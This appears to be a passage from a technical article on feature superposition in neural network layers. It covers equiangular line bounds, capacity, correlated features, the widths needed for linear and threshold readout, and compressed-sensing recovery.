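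To see why, pick a unit vector along each line and draw a graph with one point per vector, joining two points when their overlap is −α rather than α. Let A be the graph's adjacency matrix, with a 1 for each joined pair and 0 elsewhere, and let J be the matrix of all ones. The table of inner products is (1−α)I + α(J − 2A). Dividing by 2α gives

λI − A + J/2, where λ = (1−α)/(2α).

This matrix has rank at most d. Since J/2 has rank 1, a set with many more than d lines needs a graph for which λ is an eigenvalue of A with high multiplicity. Separate copies of the smallest graph whose largest eigenvalue is λ together form such a graph. If the smallest graph has g points, each copy adds g lines but only g−1 to the rank. J adds one more to the rank, so ⌊g(d−1)/(g−1)⌋ lines fit. Jiang and colleagues proved that this is the maximum once d is large enough. If no graph has λ as its largest eigenvalue,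 the maximum is d plus a term that grows more slowly than d.

For α = 1/3, the graph is two vertices joined by an edge, and the number of lines is 2(d−1). Balla, Dräxler and colleagues (2016) had shown in *Equiangular Lines and Spherical Codes in Euclidean Space* that no other fixed angle allows as many lines in high dimensions.

The formula holds only when the dimension is large enough. At α = 1/3, the maximum is 28 lines from dimension 7 until the formula starts to apply at dimension 15, according to values quoted in *Classification of equiangular lines with fixed angle arccos(1/(1+2√2))* (Gossett, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The general proof in *Equiangular lines via improved eigenvalue multiplicity* (2024) needs a dimension exponential in a power of 1/α, so the formula may not hold at the width of a real layer when the overlap is small.

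An overlap of exactly 0.1 avoids this difficulty because λ is then 4.5, and a matrix of whole numbers cannot have a fraction as an eigenvalue. So λI − A has full rank m. Adding J/2 lowers the rank by at most 1, so m is at most d+1 at every width. At width 4,096, at most 4,097 directions fit if every overlap must be exactly 0.1 or −0.1, but at least 390 million fit if the overlaps can also take any value in between.

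The exponential count therefore depends on letting overlaps vary. Balla and colleagues also proved that with t permitted angles, the number of lines is at most of order dᵗ, so a fixed list of angles cannot give exponential growth.

### Shapes in trained toy models

Training can produce regular arrangements, although it is not designed to produce any of these sets. When Elhage and colleagues trained toy models on equally important features, many feature directions formed small geometric shapes.

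| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Fraction of a dimension per feature | Overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | −0.5 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | −0.33 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 0.31 and −0.81 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | several values |

A model with more dimensions can arrange its features as several shapes in mutually perpendicular subspaces, so features in different shapes do not interfere. This combination is called a tegum product. For example, a triangle in two dimensions and an antipodal pair in a third together represent five features in three dimensions.

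These shapes do not minimise the largest overlap. Three antipodal pairs at right angles place six features at the corners of an octahedron, with a coherence of 1, the worst possible value. The six long diagonals of an icosahedron also fit in three dimensions, and they form an equiangular tight frame with a coherence of 0.45. Both sets are tight frames whose squared overlaps add up to 6, counting each pair twice. The octahedron concentrates this total in three pairs, while the icosahedron spreads it evenly over all fifteen. The octahedron works well with a ReLU because two opposite features cause errors only when both are active.

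### Capacity, or feature dimensionality

The fractions in the table measure what Elhage and colleagues call "feature dimensionality". *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) calls the same quantity "capacity".

Trained directions need not have length 1, so let aᵢ now have any length. Reading feature i along its own direction gives |aᵢ|²zᵢ plus interference of (aᵢ·aⱼ)zⱼ from each other feature j. If the feature values are independent and have equal variance, the share of the reading's variance that comes from feature i itself is

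Cᵢ = |aᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (aᵢ·aⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all m features, including i. The capacity is 1 if the direction is at right angles to all the others, and it falls as the overlaps grow.

The capacities cannot add up to more than d. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, give a short proof. Let F = a₁a₁ᵀ + … + aₘaₘᵀ, and assume that the directions span the whole space, so that F has an inverse. The denominator of Cᵢ equals aᵢᵀFaᵢ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

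|aᵢ|⁴ ≤ (aᵢᵀFaᵢ)(aᵢᵀF⁻¹aᵢ),

so Cᵢ is at most aᵢᵀF⁻¹aᵢ. Added up over all features, these upper limits give the trace of F⁻¹F, which is d.

In the pentagon, each direction has a squared overlap of 0.095 with each of two others and 0.655 with each of the remaining two, for a total of 1.5. Each direction's capacity is therefore 1/(1 + 1.5) = 2/5, and the five capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions.

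The sum reaches d only if every aᵢ is an eigenvector of F. The features then split by eigenvalue into groups that lie in mutually perpendicular subspaces, and each group is a tight frame within its own subspace. Ivanitskiy and colleagues collect results showing that a single tight frame optimises the measure, as does a tegum product of tight frames. Whether the angles are equal makes no difference, so the octahedron and the icosahedron both score the full 3.

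Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 toy models with 1,024 features each, at widths from 16 to 512 and many levels of sparsity. The capacities in every model added up to nearly the full width, falling slightly further short when features were very sparse. This is good evidence of an organised arrangement at the larger widths, because 1,024 random directions in 512 dimensions would reach only about 67 per cent of the maximum. The evidence is weak at width 16, where random directions reach about 98 per cent. They reach 99.6 per cent in the running case, so a near-perfect total in a real layer would give almost no information about how the network arranged its features.

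The shapes also depend on the network's task. Scherlis and colleagues studied a model with quadratic activations that computes a weighted sum of squared features. All the features that shared dimensions formed one large block instead of many small shapes. A feature's capacity depended on its importance, meaning its weight in the target sum. The most important features each had a whole dimension, the least important had no capacity, and only those in between shared dimensions. For features that are active 1 per cent of the time, with values spread uniformly around zero, importances within the sharing group can differ by a factor of up to about 90.

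### Correlated features

Interpreting capacity as a share of variance assumes that features are independent, which features of real text are not. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress and reconstruct lists showing which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage of Wikipedia text. Each word is a known feature, and the correlations between words come from real text.

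Correlation can make interference useful. If the features are so strongly correlated that their values, measured from their averages, vary only within a d-dimensional subspace, a network of width d can project onto that subspace and reconstruct every value exactly. The reading of feature i, which has direction aᵢ and centred value zᵢ, contains |aᵢ|²zᵢ from the feature itself, and the interference adds the missing (1−|aᵢ|²)zᵢ. The directions are also shorter, with squared lengths that add up to d, compared with about m when every feature has a direction of length 1 and a ReLU removes the interference. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, therefore favours the arrangement that uses correlations.

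In an experiment with 12 artificial features correlated in a cycle, a network with a ReLU arranged them in a circle at widths below 6. At widths from 6 to 10 it arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at width 12 all the features were perpendicular to each other. In the networks trained on text, words with related meanings formed clusters at width 200. The clusters weakened at width 800 but came back when the researchers added weight decay. The months of the year formed a circle, with "Christmas" on the same side as "December".

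In real passages, one network got much of its signal for the word "Beatles" from related words. When "Beatles" was the only active word, the network barely reconstructed it. The reconstruction was better than this in 81 per cent of the real passages that contained the word. The ReLU and a negative offset suppressed false readings in passages that had similar words but did not mention the band.

Which of the two mechanisms applied to a word depended on its frequency. In a network of width 800, a linear readout could recover at least half the variance of the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear readout. These networks are far simpler than language models, but they reproduce clusters and circles that researchers have found in language models and that an even spacing of features does not explain.

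Not every orderly arrangement involves superposition. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to give the compass direction between pairs of American cities, using data with no correlations between cities. The vectors for the 1,000 cities contained a map, and linear probes could recover the coordinates of cities they had not been fitted to. When the researchers kept only the directions that carry the coordinates, accuracy fell from 98 to 93 per cent. Two features, the coordinates, therefore account for most of the network's accuracy, which a count of 1,000 overlapping city features would miss.

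### When even spacing is the right model

Even spacing is the right model for a limit, because the Welch bound holds however a network learned its directions. It also reasonably describes a layer whose features are rare, about equally important and close to independent, since nothing about such features favours particular pairs.

The average squared overlap across a layer can hide clusters of features that overlap strongly. Suppose a million features form 50,000 clusters of 20, with an overlap of 0.3 between features in the same cluster and random overlaps elsewhere. The average is then only 0.7 per cent higher than for fully random directions. The clusters still matter because related features tend to be active together. If the 20 active features are one cluster and each has the value 1, reading any of them along its own direction gives about 6.7 instead of 1. If they come from different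 clusters, the typical error is about 0.07.

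## Setting the allowed overlap for linear readout

How much overlap a layer can tolerate depends on how many features are active at once, because each active feature adds interference to every reading. Twenty active features cause 20 times the interference of one if their contributions all have the same sign, but only four or five times as much if the signs are random, because most of the contributions then cancel. For random directions, the usual calculations for these two cases give required widths that differ by a factor of more than 30.

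### How interference adds up

Shi and colleagues divide a linear reading into the signal from feature i, the interference from other active features, and a third part, bᵢ·e. The remainder e is anything in the activations that does not come from the m features. For now, we assume that e is zero and use each feature's own unit-length direction as its probe vector, which makes the signal exactly zᵢ.

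If no overlap exceeds μ and no feature value exceeds 1 in size, each active feature adds at most μ to the interference. The total is at most kμ, or (k−1)μ when feature i is active. If μ is below ε/k, every error is below ε. In the running case the allowed overlap is 0.5/20 = 0.025, so any two directions must be at least 88.6° apart.

With random directions, interference is usually much smaller than the bound kμ. The overlaps average zero with a standard deviation of 1/√d, and the variances of independent contributions add, so the interference from k features of value 1 has a standard deviation of √(k/d). In the running case, that is 0.07. Among a million readings of the same activation vector, the largest error is typically about 0.34. The largest overlap between any two of those million directions is about 0.11, which makes the bound kμ about 2.2.

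Using k, the number of active features, treats every active feature as having full strength. When feature values vary, the worst-case limit is μ times the sum of their absolute values, and the typical error is the square root of the sum of their squares, divided by √d. A hundred features with the value 0.1 therefore count as ten full-strength features in the worst-case limit but as only one in the typical error. If many active features are weak, using k overstates the interference, especially in the typical case.

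### One readout for every sparse input

Garg and colleagues ask for the smallest width, d(m, k, ε), at which some choice of m feature directions and m probe vectors reads every feature with an error below ε. The same probes must work for every input with at most k active features and values between −1 and 1. Their first theorem is that, for some constant C,

d(m, k, ε) ≤ C·k² ln m / ε².

The proof uses the random construction. If the width is at least (2/μ²)(2 ln m + ln(1/δ)), m random sign vectors have every overlap below μ with probability at least 1−δ. Setting the allowed overlap μ to ε/k gives the theorem. For a fixed k and ε, the number of readable features therefore grows exponentially with the width, just as the number of nearly perpendicular directions does. But doubling the number of active features, k, quadruples the required width.

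Researchers in other fields had already used small overlaps in this way. *On Deterministic Sketching and Streaming for Sparse Recovery and Norm Estimation* (2012) shows that any set of unit vectors with small overlaps can be used to compress a long list of numbers so that any single entry can later be estimated, with an error proportional to the sum of the list's absolute values. Hyperdimensional computing represents symbols as long random vectors and a set of symbols as the sum of their vectors. *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing* (2020) proves that a cut-off at ½ correctly identifies the members of every set of up to k symbols if all overlaps are below 1/(2k), which is the same rule with ε = ½.

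### Why the width must grow almost as k²

By the Welch bound, μ is at least of order 1/√d once there are at least twice as many features as dimensions, so keeping kμ below ε takes a width of order k²/ε², or about 1,600 in the running case. Shi and colleagues point out that this limits only the kμ argument, and that other probe vectors might succeed at a smaller width.

The second theorem of Garg and colleagues covers every choice of directions and probes. If ε is greater than √5·k^(3/2)/√m, then

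d(m, k, ε) ≥ c·(k²/ln k)·ln(m/k),

where c depends only on ε. The condition requires ε to exceed 0.2 in the running case, so a permitted error of 0.5 satisfies it. Apart from constants, the lower bound falls short of the upper bound mainly by the factor ln k, which is about 3 when k is 20. The same lower bound applies to features that are either 0 or 1 when each probe has its own cut-off.

The proof assumes that the readout works at a smaller width, then finds an input on which it fails. The numbers in brackets are for the running case.

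1. Write the inner products bᵢ·aⱼ in an m-by-m table. Its rank is at most d. Switching on one feature at a time shows that every diagonal entry is greater than 1−ε.
2. Choose any r = m/(4k+1) features (12,346) and keep only their rows and columns. The smaller table also has rank at most d. By Alon's rank bound, a table of this size with no off-diagonal entry above ε/k would need a higher rank. So every group of r features contains an interfering pair, in which one feature's probe picks up more than ε/k (0.025) of the other.
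3. Draw a graph with one point per feature and a link between each interfering pair. No r points are free of links among themselves. Turán's theorem gives the smallest number of links for which this is possible: divide the points into r−1 groups of nearly equal size and link every pair within each group. The graph therefore has at least 2km links (40 million).
4. Each link corresponds to at least one off-diagonal entry above ε/k in absolute value. The table has m rows, so some row i contains at least 2k of these entries (40).
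5. At least k of those entries have the same sign, by the pigeonhole principle. Switch on the corresponding k features with the value 1 and leave feature i off. The interference on feature i is now more than k·(ε/k) = ε, which contradicts the assumption.

The proof applies Alon's bound to every group of features because applying it once to the whole table would give only one interfering pair, which might add little more than ε/k to a reading and so lead to no contradiction. Since every group contains an interfering pair, Turán's theorem implies that some feature interferes with many others. The last step needs 2k of these partners because features may be unable to take negative values. If they could, k partners would be enough, since each feature's sign could match that of its overlap.

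The constant c is unknown, so the theorem gives no number for a particular layer. The rank-and-trace argument behind the Welch bound gives a weaker limit with a known constant. In a working readout, the absolute values of the k largest off-diagonal entries in any row must add up to less than ε, so all the other entries are below ε/k. This keeps the sum of the table's squared entries small, so its rank can't be much less than k²(1−ε)²/ε². In the running case, this means any linear readout that works on every input needs a width of about 400 or more.

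### Feature directions that nearly coincide

Garg and colleagues show that fixed linear probes can read features accurately even when all the feature directions are almost parallel. Because overlaps among the feature directions don't determine whether a readout works, the lower-bound proof uses overlaps between probes and feature directions.

A simplified version of their construction needs only two extra dimensions. Start with m unit vectors cᵢ that have small overlaps, and add two axes, u and v, at right angles to each other and to all the cᵢ. Set

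aᵢ = cᵢ + λu and bᵢ = cᵢ + λv.

The extra terms vanish from every inner product between a probe and a feature direction, so bᵢ·aⱼ = cᵢ·cⱼ, and the readings are exactly the same as before. The feature directions, however, now share a large component along u. With λ = 3, two of them overlap by about 0.9, so they are only 26° apart. Each feature's probe, meanwhile, is 84° from the feature's own direction. (Garg and colleagues choose u and v from the same nearly perpendicular family as the cᵢ, which adds some interference and requires a larger width.)

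Linear readout depends on the overlap between each feature's direction and the other features' probe vectors, so a large measured overlap between two feature directions does not prove that the features are hard to read. A sparse autoencoder has separate weights for reading features and for rebuilding the activations, and the two sets often differ. Garg and colleagues note that this has caused confusion about which set holds the "true" feature vectors. On their account, the rebuilding weights correspond to feature directions and the reading weights to probes.

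This freedom comes from long vectors. With λ = 3, the directions and probes are about 3.2 long, and 20 active features of value 1 move the activations 60 units along u. If no direction or probe is longer than γ, the cosine of the angle between a feature's direction and its probe must be at least (1−ε)/γ². At γ = 1, as the permitted error shrinks to zero, each probe must line up with its feature's direction, and different features' directions must be at right angles.

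At realistic errors, features can still overlap substantially even when the length of their vectors is limited. With vectors no longer than 1, the argument of Garg and colleagues limits the overlap between two features to about 0.15 at an error of 0.01 and about 0.56 at an error of 0.1. At the running case's error of 0.5, it gives no limit. For example, the Kerdock directions at width 4,096 overlap by at most 1/64, but tilting each one towards the same extra axis, while keeping its length at 1, can make every pair of features overlap by about 0.49. With the probes unchanged, a lone active feature of value 1 is read as 0.71, and with 20 active features every error stays below 0.5.

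### A guarantee for one set of active features

A readout that works on every input must also handle combinations of features that never occur together. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, asks for less. Fix one set of k active features, draw all m directions at random, and use each direction as its own probe. With probability at least 1−δ, every one of the m readings has an error below ε if

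d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

The required width now grows in proportion to k instead of k².

To prove this, Vompa fixes one feature's direction and considers its overlaps with the k active directions. These overlaps are independent and symmetric around zero, and large values are no more likely than under a normal distribution with variance 1/d. The probability that their sum, weighted by the feature values, reaches ε is therefore at most 2 exp(−dε²/(2k)). Adding this bound over all m readings gives the theorem. The feature values can follow any distribution between −1 and 1 that does not depend on the directions.

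*A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing* had already compared the two kinds of guarantee. It called the worst-case restriction, that k must be far below √d, "unappealing", and derived the same growth of width in proportion to k for sets of symbols. Vompa extends the result to features of varying strength and adds noise. Reserving a fraction α of the permitted error for noise multiplies the required width by 1/(1−α)², so reserving half the error quadruples the width.

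Vompa also compared the predicted failure rates with simulations, running 40,000 trials for each combination of active features (up to 24), total features (up to 4,096) and width (64 to 512). A bell-curve version of the formula came close to the measured rates as failures became rare, down to 0.25 per cent, the lowest rate that 40,000 trials could measure reliably. The simulations used random directions, so they support the formula but don't show that it describes a trained network. Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative.

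### Widths for the running case

The table gives the widths for a million features, 20 active at once and a permitted error of 0.5, without noise.

| What the readout must handle | Feature directions | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Every set of 20, using the kμ rule | Random, 99% chance of success | about 103,000 |
| Every set of 20, counting the sets directly | Random, 99% chance of success | about 43,000 |
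| Every set of 20 | Kerdock | 4,096 |
| One fixed set of 20 | Random, 99% chance of success | about 3,060 |
| Every set of 20, lower limit | Any directions and probes | about 400 |

The figure of about 100,000 is based on the random construction with an allowed overlap of 0.025 and a 99 per cent chance of drawing a suitable set of directions. If such a set only has to exist, the figure falls to about 88,000.

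The second row applies Vompa's bound to every possible active set. There are about 4 × 10¹⁰¹ sets of 20 features, and about a million ways to assign signs to their values. Adding up the failure probabilities for all these combinations multiplies the quantity inside the logarithm by their number, which raises the logarithm from 19 to 267. The logarithm of the number of sets is roughly proportional to k, so the width becomes proportional to k² instead of k. A sharper proof could not lower the figure much for random directions, because at a width of 32,000 the 20 strongest overlaps of an ordinary feature already add up to about 0.5.

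Well-chosen directions need far less width. *Association schemes related to universally optimal configurations* (Abdukhalikov, Bannai and Suda, 2008) connects Kerdock codes with mutually unbiased bases, which are sets of perpendicular axes in which any two axes from different sets have the same absolute overlap. In a layer of width 4,096, Kerdock directions cause interference of at most 20/64, or 0.31, when 20 features are active. The layer can therefore meet the worst-case guarantee in the running case, and could meet it with up to 31 active features.

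The width of 100,000 is therefore required only for random directions. It is sufficient for a million linearly readable features but not necessary, so it does not rule out holding that many in a layer of width 4,096. The Kerdock arrangement does not show that trained networks meet the guarantee, since nothing in particular pushes training toward such a precise pattern.

Random directions at width 4,096 still work well for a fixed set. By Vompa's bound, the probability that any of the million readings is off by 0.5 or more is at most 1.5 in 100,000. The bound keeps that probability at or below 1 per cent for up to 26 active features. But if half of the permitted error is reserved for noise, keeping the probability of failure to 1 per cent with 20 active features requires a width of about 12,200.

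### Where the logarithm belongs

One estimate of how many features can be active combines the two cases. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma suggests that m directions fit in d dimensions with overlaps of at most about √(8 ln m/d). The estimate treats this maximum as the typical overlap, although typical overlaps may be smaller, and adds the k contributions as if their signs were random, for a total of √(8k ln m/d). Requiring the total to be less than 1 gives k < d/(8 ln m), or about 37 active features in the running case.

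The estimate combines a worst-case size for each overlap with a typical-case rule for adding them. The typical overlap between random directions is 1/√d, with no logarithm, so the interference on one reading is about 0.07 in the running case. The estimate gives 0.73, ten times too much. With 100 features in 100 dimensions, it also allows fewer than three active features, although 100 perpendicular directions can all be active without interference.

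Correcting the overlap changes the limit to k < d. At that limit, the interference on a single reading is typically as large as the signal, so k has to be well below d for the reading to be useful. A layer of width 4,096 with 20 active features meets this condition.

The limit on k does need a logarithm if all m readings have to be correct at once, because the largest of a million random errors is about five times the typical one. With a permitted error of ε = 0.5, Vompa's condition is k ≤ d/(8 ln(2m/δ)), which looks almost the same as the mixed estimate. The resemblance is a coincidence, because Vompa's logarithm comes from the number of readings that could go wrong and the 8 comes from the permitted error. With a different ε, the two formulas would no longer look alike.

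### Small errors and explained variance

Prieto and colleagues use a stricter standard for a linear readout than a permitted error of 0.5. They count a feature as being in "linear superposition" if a linear readout explains nearly all of the variance in its value. A layer holds far fewer features by this standard.

For features whose values are uncorrelated, the shares of variance that a linear readout can explain add up to at most d, the layer's width. This follows from a result Shi and colleagues give for the minimum squared error. At width 4,096, at most 8,192 such features can each have half their variance explained. With a million features, the average share is at most about 0.4 per cent.

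The same layer can still read all million features with errors below 0.5, because each feature is rare. A feature active on one input in 50,000 has a variance of 0.00002, while the interference on its reading has a variance of about 0.005. The interference is large compared with the feature's variance but small compared with its value when active. A claim that a feature is "linearly readable" therefore needs to specify both the error measure and the amount allowed.

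### Which guarantee suits a trained network

Vompa's theorem applies to a fixed set of active features and randomly drawn directions, whereas a trained network has fixed directions and many different inputs. Even so, if readout fails with probability at most δ over the draw of directions for each set of active features, the expected share of inputs on which it fails is also at most δ. In the running case, at least 99 per cent of random draws give a readout that fails on no more than 0.15 per cent of inputs. This holds however strongly features occur together, as long as the directions do not depend on which features occur together.

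Other results fix the directions and choose the active features at random. In *Why Gabor Frames?*, Bajwa, Calderbank and Jafarpour (2010) study a procedure that takes the inner product with every direction and keeps the features whose readings exceed a threshold. They prove that it finds the right features for most sets of up to order d/log d active features, if the active values have similar sizes. The proof requires the largest overlap to be of order 1/√d and each direction's average overlap with all the others to be at most of order 1/d. An earlier guarantee for the same procedure covered only up to order √d active features. *Sparse Signal Processing with Frame Theory* (2012) explains that the average matters because, when the active features are chosen at random, the sum of their overlaps is usually close to its expected value.

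Requiring a small average overlap is a real restriction. The token vectors Luisto measured in GPT-2 overlapped by 0.27 on average. If feature directions had the same average and each served as its own probe, 20 active features would add about 5.4 to the typical reading, because overlaps with a positive average do not cancel. Separate probe vectors can remove most of this interference if it comes from one component that all the directions share, as in the construction with the axis u.

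Training also makes feature directions depend on which features occur together, which breaks the independence that Vompa's theorem assumes. In the networks of Prieto and colleagues, related words had similar directions and helped reconstruct one another. This can make a readout more accurate on ordinary text than the random formula predicts. But as Vompa argues, a network may also need to handle unusual combinations such as "Christmas in July", where familiar associations do not help. A low average error on ordinary text is little evidence of a low error on such inputs.

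An intermediate guarantee, between one fixed set and every possible set, covers all the sets of features that occur in a given collection of text. For N sets, Vompa's formula becomes d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2mN/δ). Covering ten trillion sets of 20 features would need a width of about 7,850, less than a tenth of the 103,000 from the kμ rule. At width 4,096, the formula covers about 650 such sets at once with 99 per cent confidence. The calculation still assumes that the directions are drawn without regard to those sets, so for a trained network it is a benchmark to compare against measurements.

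The typical-case results do not cover inputs chosen by an adversary. With a million random directions at width 4,096, about eight well-chosen active features can push an ordinary absent feature's reading above 0.5. Such combinations are extremely rare among randomly chosen sets, but an adversary who knows the directions can search for them. The adversary may not be able to use them, because a person chooses text rather than features, and some combinations may not correspond to any text.

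Random and adversarial disturbances from outside the m features show a similar difference. The noise results in *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing* imply that a Kerdock readout with 20 active features can tolerate random noise of length about 1.9, at a 1 per cent failure rate. If an adversary chooses the disturbance, the guarantee covers only lengths below 0.19. For comparison, the activation vector is typically about 4.5 long.

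The typical-case guarantee is therefore the better starting point for estimating how many features a layer can use on ordinary text, with a correction for directions that are not random. A probe that must detect something an adversary wants to hide needs the worst-case guarantee, at least over the feature combinations that text can produce. Nobody has a list of those combinations for a real language model, so the width such a probe needs is known only to lie somewhere between the results of the two calculations.

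## What thresholds and sparse recovery add

The widths so far assume fixed linear probes. A neuron in the next layer can also add a bias and set negative results to zero, and a program outside the network can search for the active features separately for each input. How much this helps depends on whether the readout must recover a feature's value or only detect its presence, and whether it must work for every set of active features or only for most of them.

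### Two features in one dimension

The one-dimensional layer described earlier stores two features, each active with probability p, in opposite directions, so its activation is x = z₁ − z₂. A ReLU readout is wrong only when both features are active, which happens with probability p². Each feature has variance p(1−p), and Shi and colleagues calculate that the readout explains a share 1 − p/(1−p) of that variance. This share is 99 per cent at p = 0.01 and approaches 100 per cent as the features become rarer.

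The best linear estimate of z₁, p + x/2, explains exactly 50 per cent of the variance in z₁ at every p. At p = 0.01, the estimate is 0.51 when only the first feature is active and −0.49 when only the second is. A linear function of x can't respond to one feature without responding just as strongly to the other. The second feature is active as often as the first, so making both rarer does not make the errors rarer relative to the first feature.

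In the running case, which shows the same contrast on a larger scale, a linear readout explains at most about 0.4 per cent of the average feature's variance. Suppose the readout instead outputs 1 if a reading exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. For random directions, the interference has a standard deviation of 0.07, so only interference of more than seven standard deviations causes an error. By the normal approximation, the mean squared error is then about 4 × 10⁻¹³, against a feature variance of 2 × 10⁻⁵, which leaves a fraction of about 2 × 10⁻⁸ of the variance unexplained.

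### Why the worst-case width stays the same

This seems to conflict with a corollary by Garg and colleagues that adding a bias and an activation function does not lower the worst-case width. Suppose each feature has a probe vector, a bias and a nondecreasing activation function, and the output is positive exactly when the feature is present, for every set of up to k active features. For k below √m, the width must still be at least of order (k²/ln k) ln(m/k), as for linear probes.

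The proof uses the fact that a function that never decreases cannot reverse the order of two readings. The output is higher on every input that has the feature than on every input that lacks it, so the raw linear reading must be too. A cut-off on the raw reading would therefore also separate the two groups of inputs, and the lower bound already covers cut-offs.

Both results hold in the one-dimensional layer. If at most one feature is active, a cut-off at ½ on x detects the first feature without any ReLU. If both are active, x is 0, just as when neither is, so no function of x can tell the two cases apart. The ReLU reduces the error on inputs where detection already worked, by turning a reading of −1 for an absent feature into 0, but it doesn't make detection work on any other inputs. When features are rare, at most one is active in nearly all inputs, so the explained variance rises sharply.

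A negative bias can also remove small positive interference. Elhage and colleagues gave their toy models a trainable bias partly so that the models could discard small amounts of noise. But a negative bias also lowers the readings of active features by its full magnitude.

### How many active features a threshold can handle

Ivanitskiy and colleagues analyse the readout of those toy models, ReLU(aᵢ·x + cᵢ), where aᵢ is both the direction of feature i and its probe, and cᵢ is its bias. They require only that the output be positive for exactly the features that are present. They restrict feature values to 0 and 1, because otherwise an active feature could be too weak to distinguish from an absent one.

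Their first theorem lets every feature be active independently with the same probability. If the directions have unit length and form a tight frame, the readout identifies the active features with probability at least 1−δ when their expected number is at most

d · (1/(8 ln(2m/δ)) − μ/6).

When the coherence μ is small compared with 1/ln m, this limit grows as d/ln m. The bias that achieves it is −½ minus the average interference. If the directions also add up to zero, this bias is −½ + k/m for every feature, where k is the expected number of active features. Trained toy models also have small negative biases that are nearly the same for all features.

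A bias that works in the worst case exists if and only if, for every feature, the highest possible reading when the feature is absent is below the lowest possible reading when it is present. The highest reading when absent is the sum of the feature's k largest positive overlaps with other features. The lowest reading when present is 1 minus the summed sizes of its k−1 most negative overlaps. Anyone who has the directions can check this condition by sorting each feature's overlaps. For random Gaussian directions, the largest k that meets it is at least of order √(d/ln m) and at most of order √d.

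For an equiangular tight frame of more than d+1 directions, the test reduces to (2k−1)μ < 1. Every overlap has size μ, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that at most one direction in such a frame can have far more overlaps of one sign than the other. Some feature therefore has enough overlaps of each sign for the worst case to happen.

In their example of 50 directions in 25 dimensions, the Welch bound gives a coherence of 1/7. With three active features, the reading is at most 3/7 for an absent feature and at least 1 − 2/7 = 5/7 for a present one, so any cut-off between those values works. With four, the reading for an absent feature can rise to 4/7 and the reading for a present one can fall to 1 − 3/7 = 4/7, so the guarantee holds only up to three active features.

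Ivanitskiy and colleagues nevertheless illustrate a case with six active features in which a cut-off at 6/7 identifies exactly those six. Six overlaps of 1/7 can't push an absent feature above 6/7, so there are no false positives. A present feature exceeds 6/7 only if at least three of its five overlaps with the other active features are positive, and exact recovery requires this of all six. If the signs were set by coin tosses, about 6 per cent of sets of six would meet this condition. Recovery can therefore succeed beyond the guarantee, but it is far from reliable for six active features with this frame and cut-off.

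In the running case, the exact test gives (2k−1)/64 < 1 for the Kerdock directions, so a threshold readout works for every set of up to 32 active features. This holds even though the directions are not an equiangular tight frame, since some pairs are at right angles. Surprisingly, for about a million of the same directions, the random-set theorem guarantees only 16 active features on average at a 1 per cent failure rate. The lower figure is an artefact of the theorem's constants, because a readout that works on every set of 32 also works on random ones. For directions with a coherence of about 1/√d, the d/ln m guarantee exceeds the √d guarantee only above a width of about 10,400.

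Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, give a sharper answer for random sets. With Gaussian directions and all sets of k features equally likely, the width at which a common cut-off starts to identify every feature correctly is

k · (√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(m−k)))²

in the limit of large k. The first square root allows for the most suppressed of the k present features, and the second for the highest reading among the m−k absent ones. The formula gives about 1,190 in the running case. At k = 20 it is only a guide, and by the normal approximation about one input in five would still have an error at that width. Reducing the failures to 1 per cent takes a width of about 1,700, with the cut-off at 0.62. It belongs above ½ because there are 50,000 absent features for every present one, so the largest error among the absent features is likely to be bigger. By the same calculation,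 a layer of width 4,096 can handle about 46 randomly chosen active features.

### Searching for the active features

Compressed sensing is the study of how to recover a long list with few non-zero entries from a much shorter list of weighted sums. Here the feature values are the long list and the activations are the short one. The theory assumes that the decoder is given the feature directions.

There are far too many possible sets of active features for the decoder to try them all. Basis pursuit instead chooses, from all lists of feature values that reproduce the activations exactly, the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. Computers can solve this problem efficiently.

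For the three directions at 120° in a plane, with feature values 1, 1, 0, a ReLU readout gives ½, ½, 0. The lists that fit the activation vector are 1+t, 1+t, t for any number t, and basis pursuit picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. If feature values can't be negative, that list is at t = 0, and basis pursuit returns the correct values. If negative values are allowed, it returns 0, 0, −1, which is wrong. Whether basis pursuit succeeds depends on the directions and on any known constraints on the values.

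The usual condition on the directions is the restricted isometry property. It holds for groups of size s, with distortion ρ, if every list of values with at most s non-zero entries produces an activation vector whose squared length is between 1−ρ and 1+ρ times that of the list. Here s = 2k, because the difference between two lists with k non-zero entries has at most 2k. If ρ is below 1, a non-zero difference can't produce a zero vector, so two different lists can't give the same activations. Vompa cites a stronger condition from Emmanuel Candès: if ρ is below √2 − 1, or about 0.414, basis pursuit recovers every list with up to k non-zero entries. With noise, a modified version of basis pursuit has an error at most proportional to the size of the noise.

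Random directions satisfy the condition at a width of order k ln(m/k), and Vompa also cites a matching lower bound for recovery that is stable in this sense. Once the width is a large enough multiple of k, the probability that a given group of 2k directions has too much distortion falls as e^(−cd), for some constant c. There are at most (em/2k)^(2k) such groups, and the logarithm of this number is of order k ln(m/k), so a width of that order makes the total probability of failure small. With linear probes the probability falls only as e^(−dε²/(2k)), and the extra k in the exponent raises the width for random directions to order k².

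The constants are large, however. In the running case k ln(m/k) is only 216, but the standard form of this argument needs a width of about 28,000 to keep the distortion below 0.414 for every group of 40 Gaussian directions. That is not much less than the 43,000 that linear probes need for every set of 20 when the directions are random. The required width is far smaller for typical active sets. Li and colleagues quote about 2k ln(m/k), or 430 in the running case, for basis pursuit with non-negative values and no noise, and about 2k ln(m−k), or 550, for the Lasso, a related method that allows some mismatch with the activations in exchange for smaller feature values.

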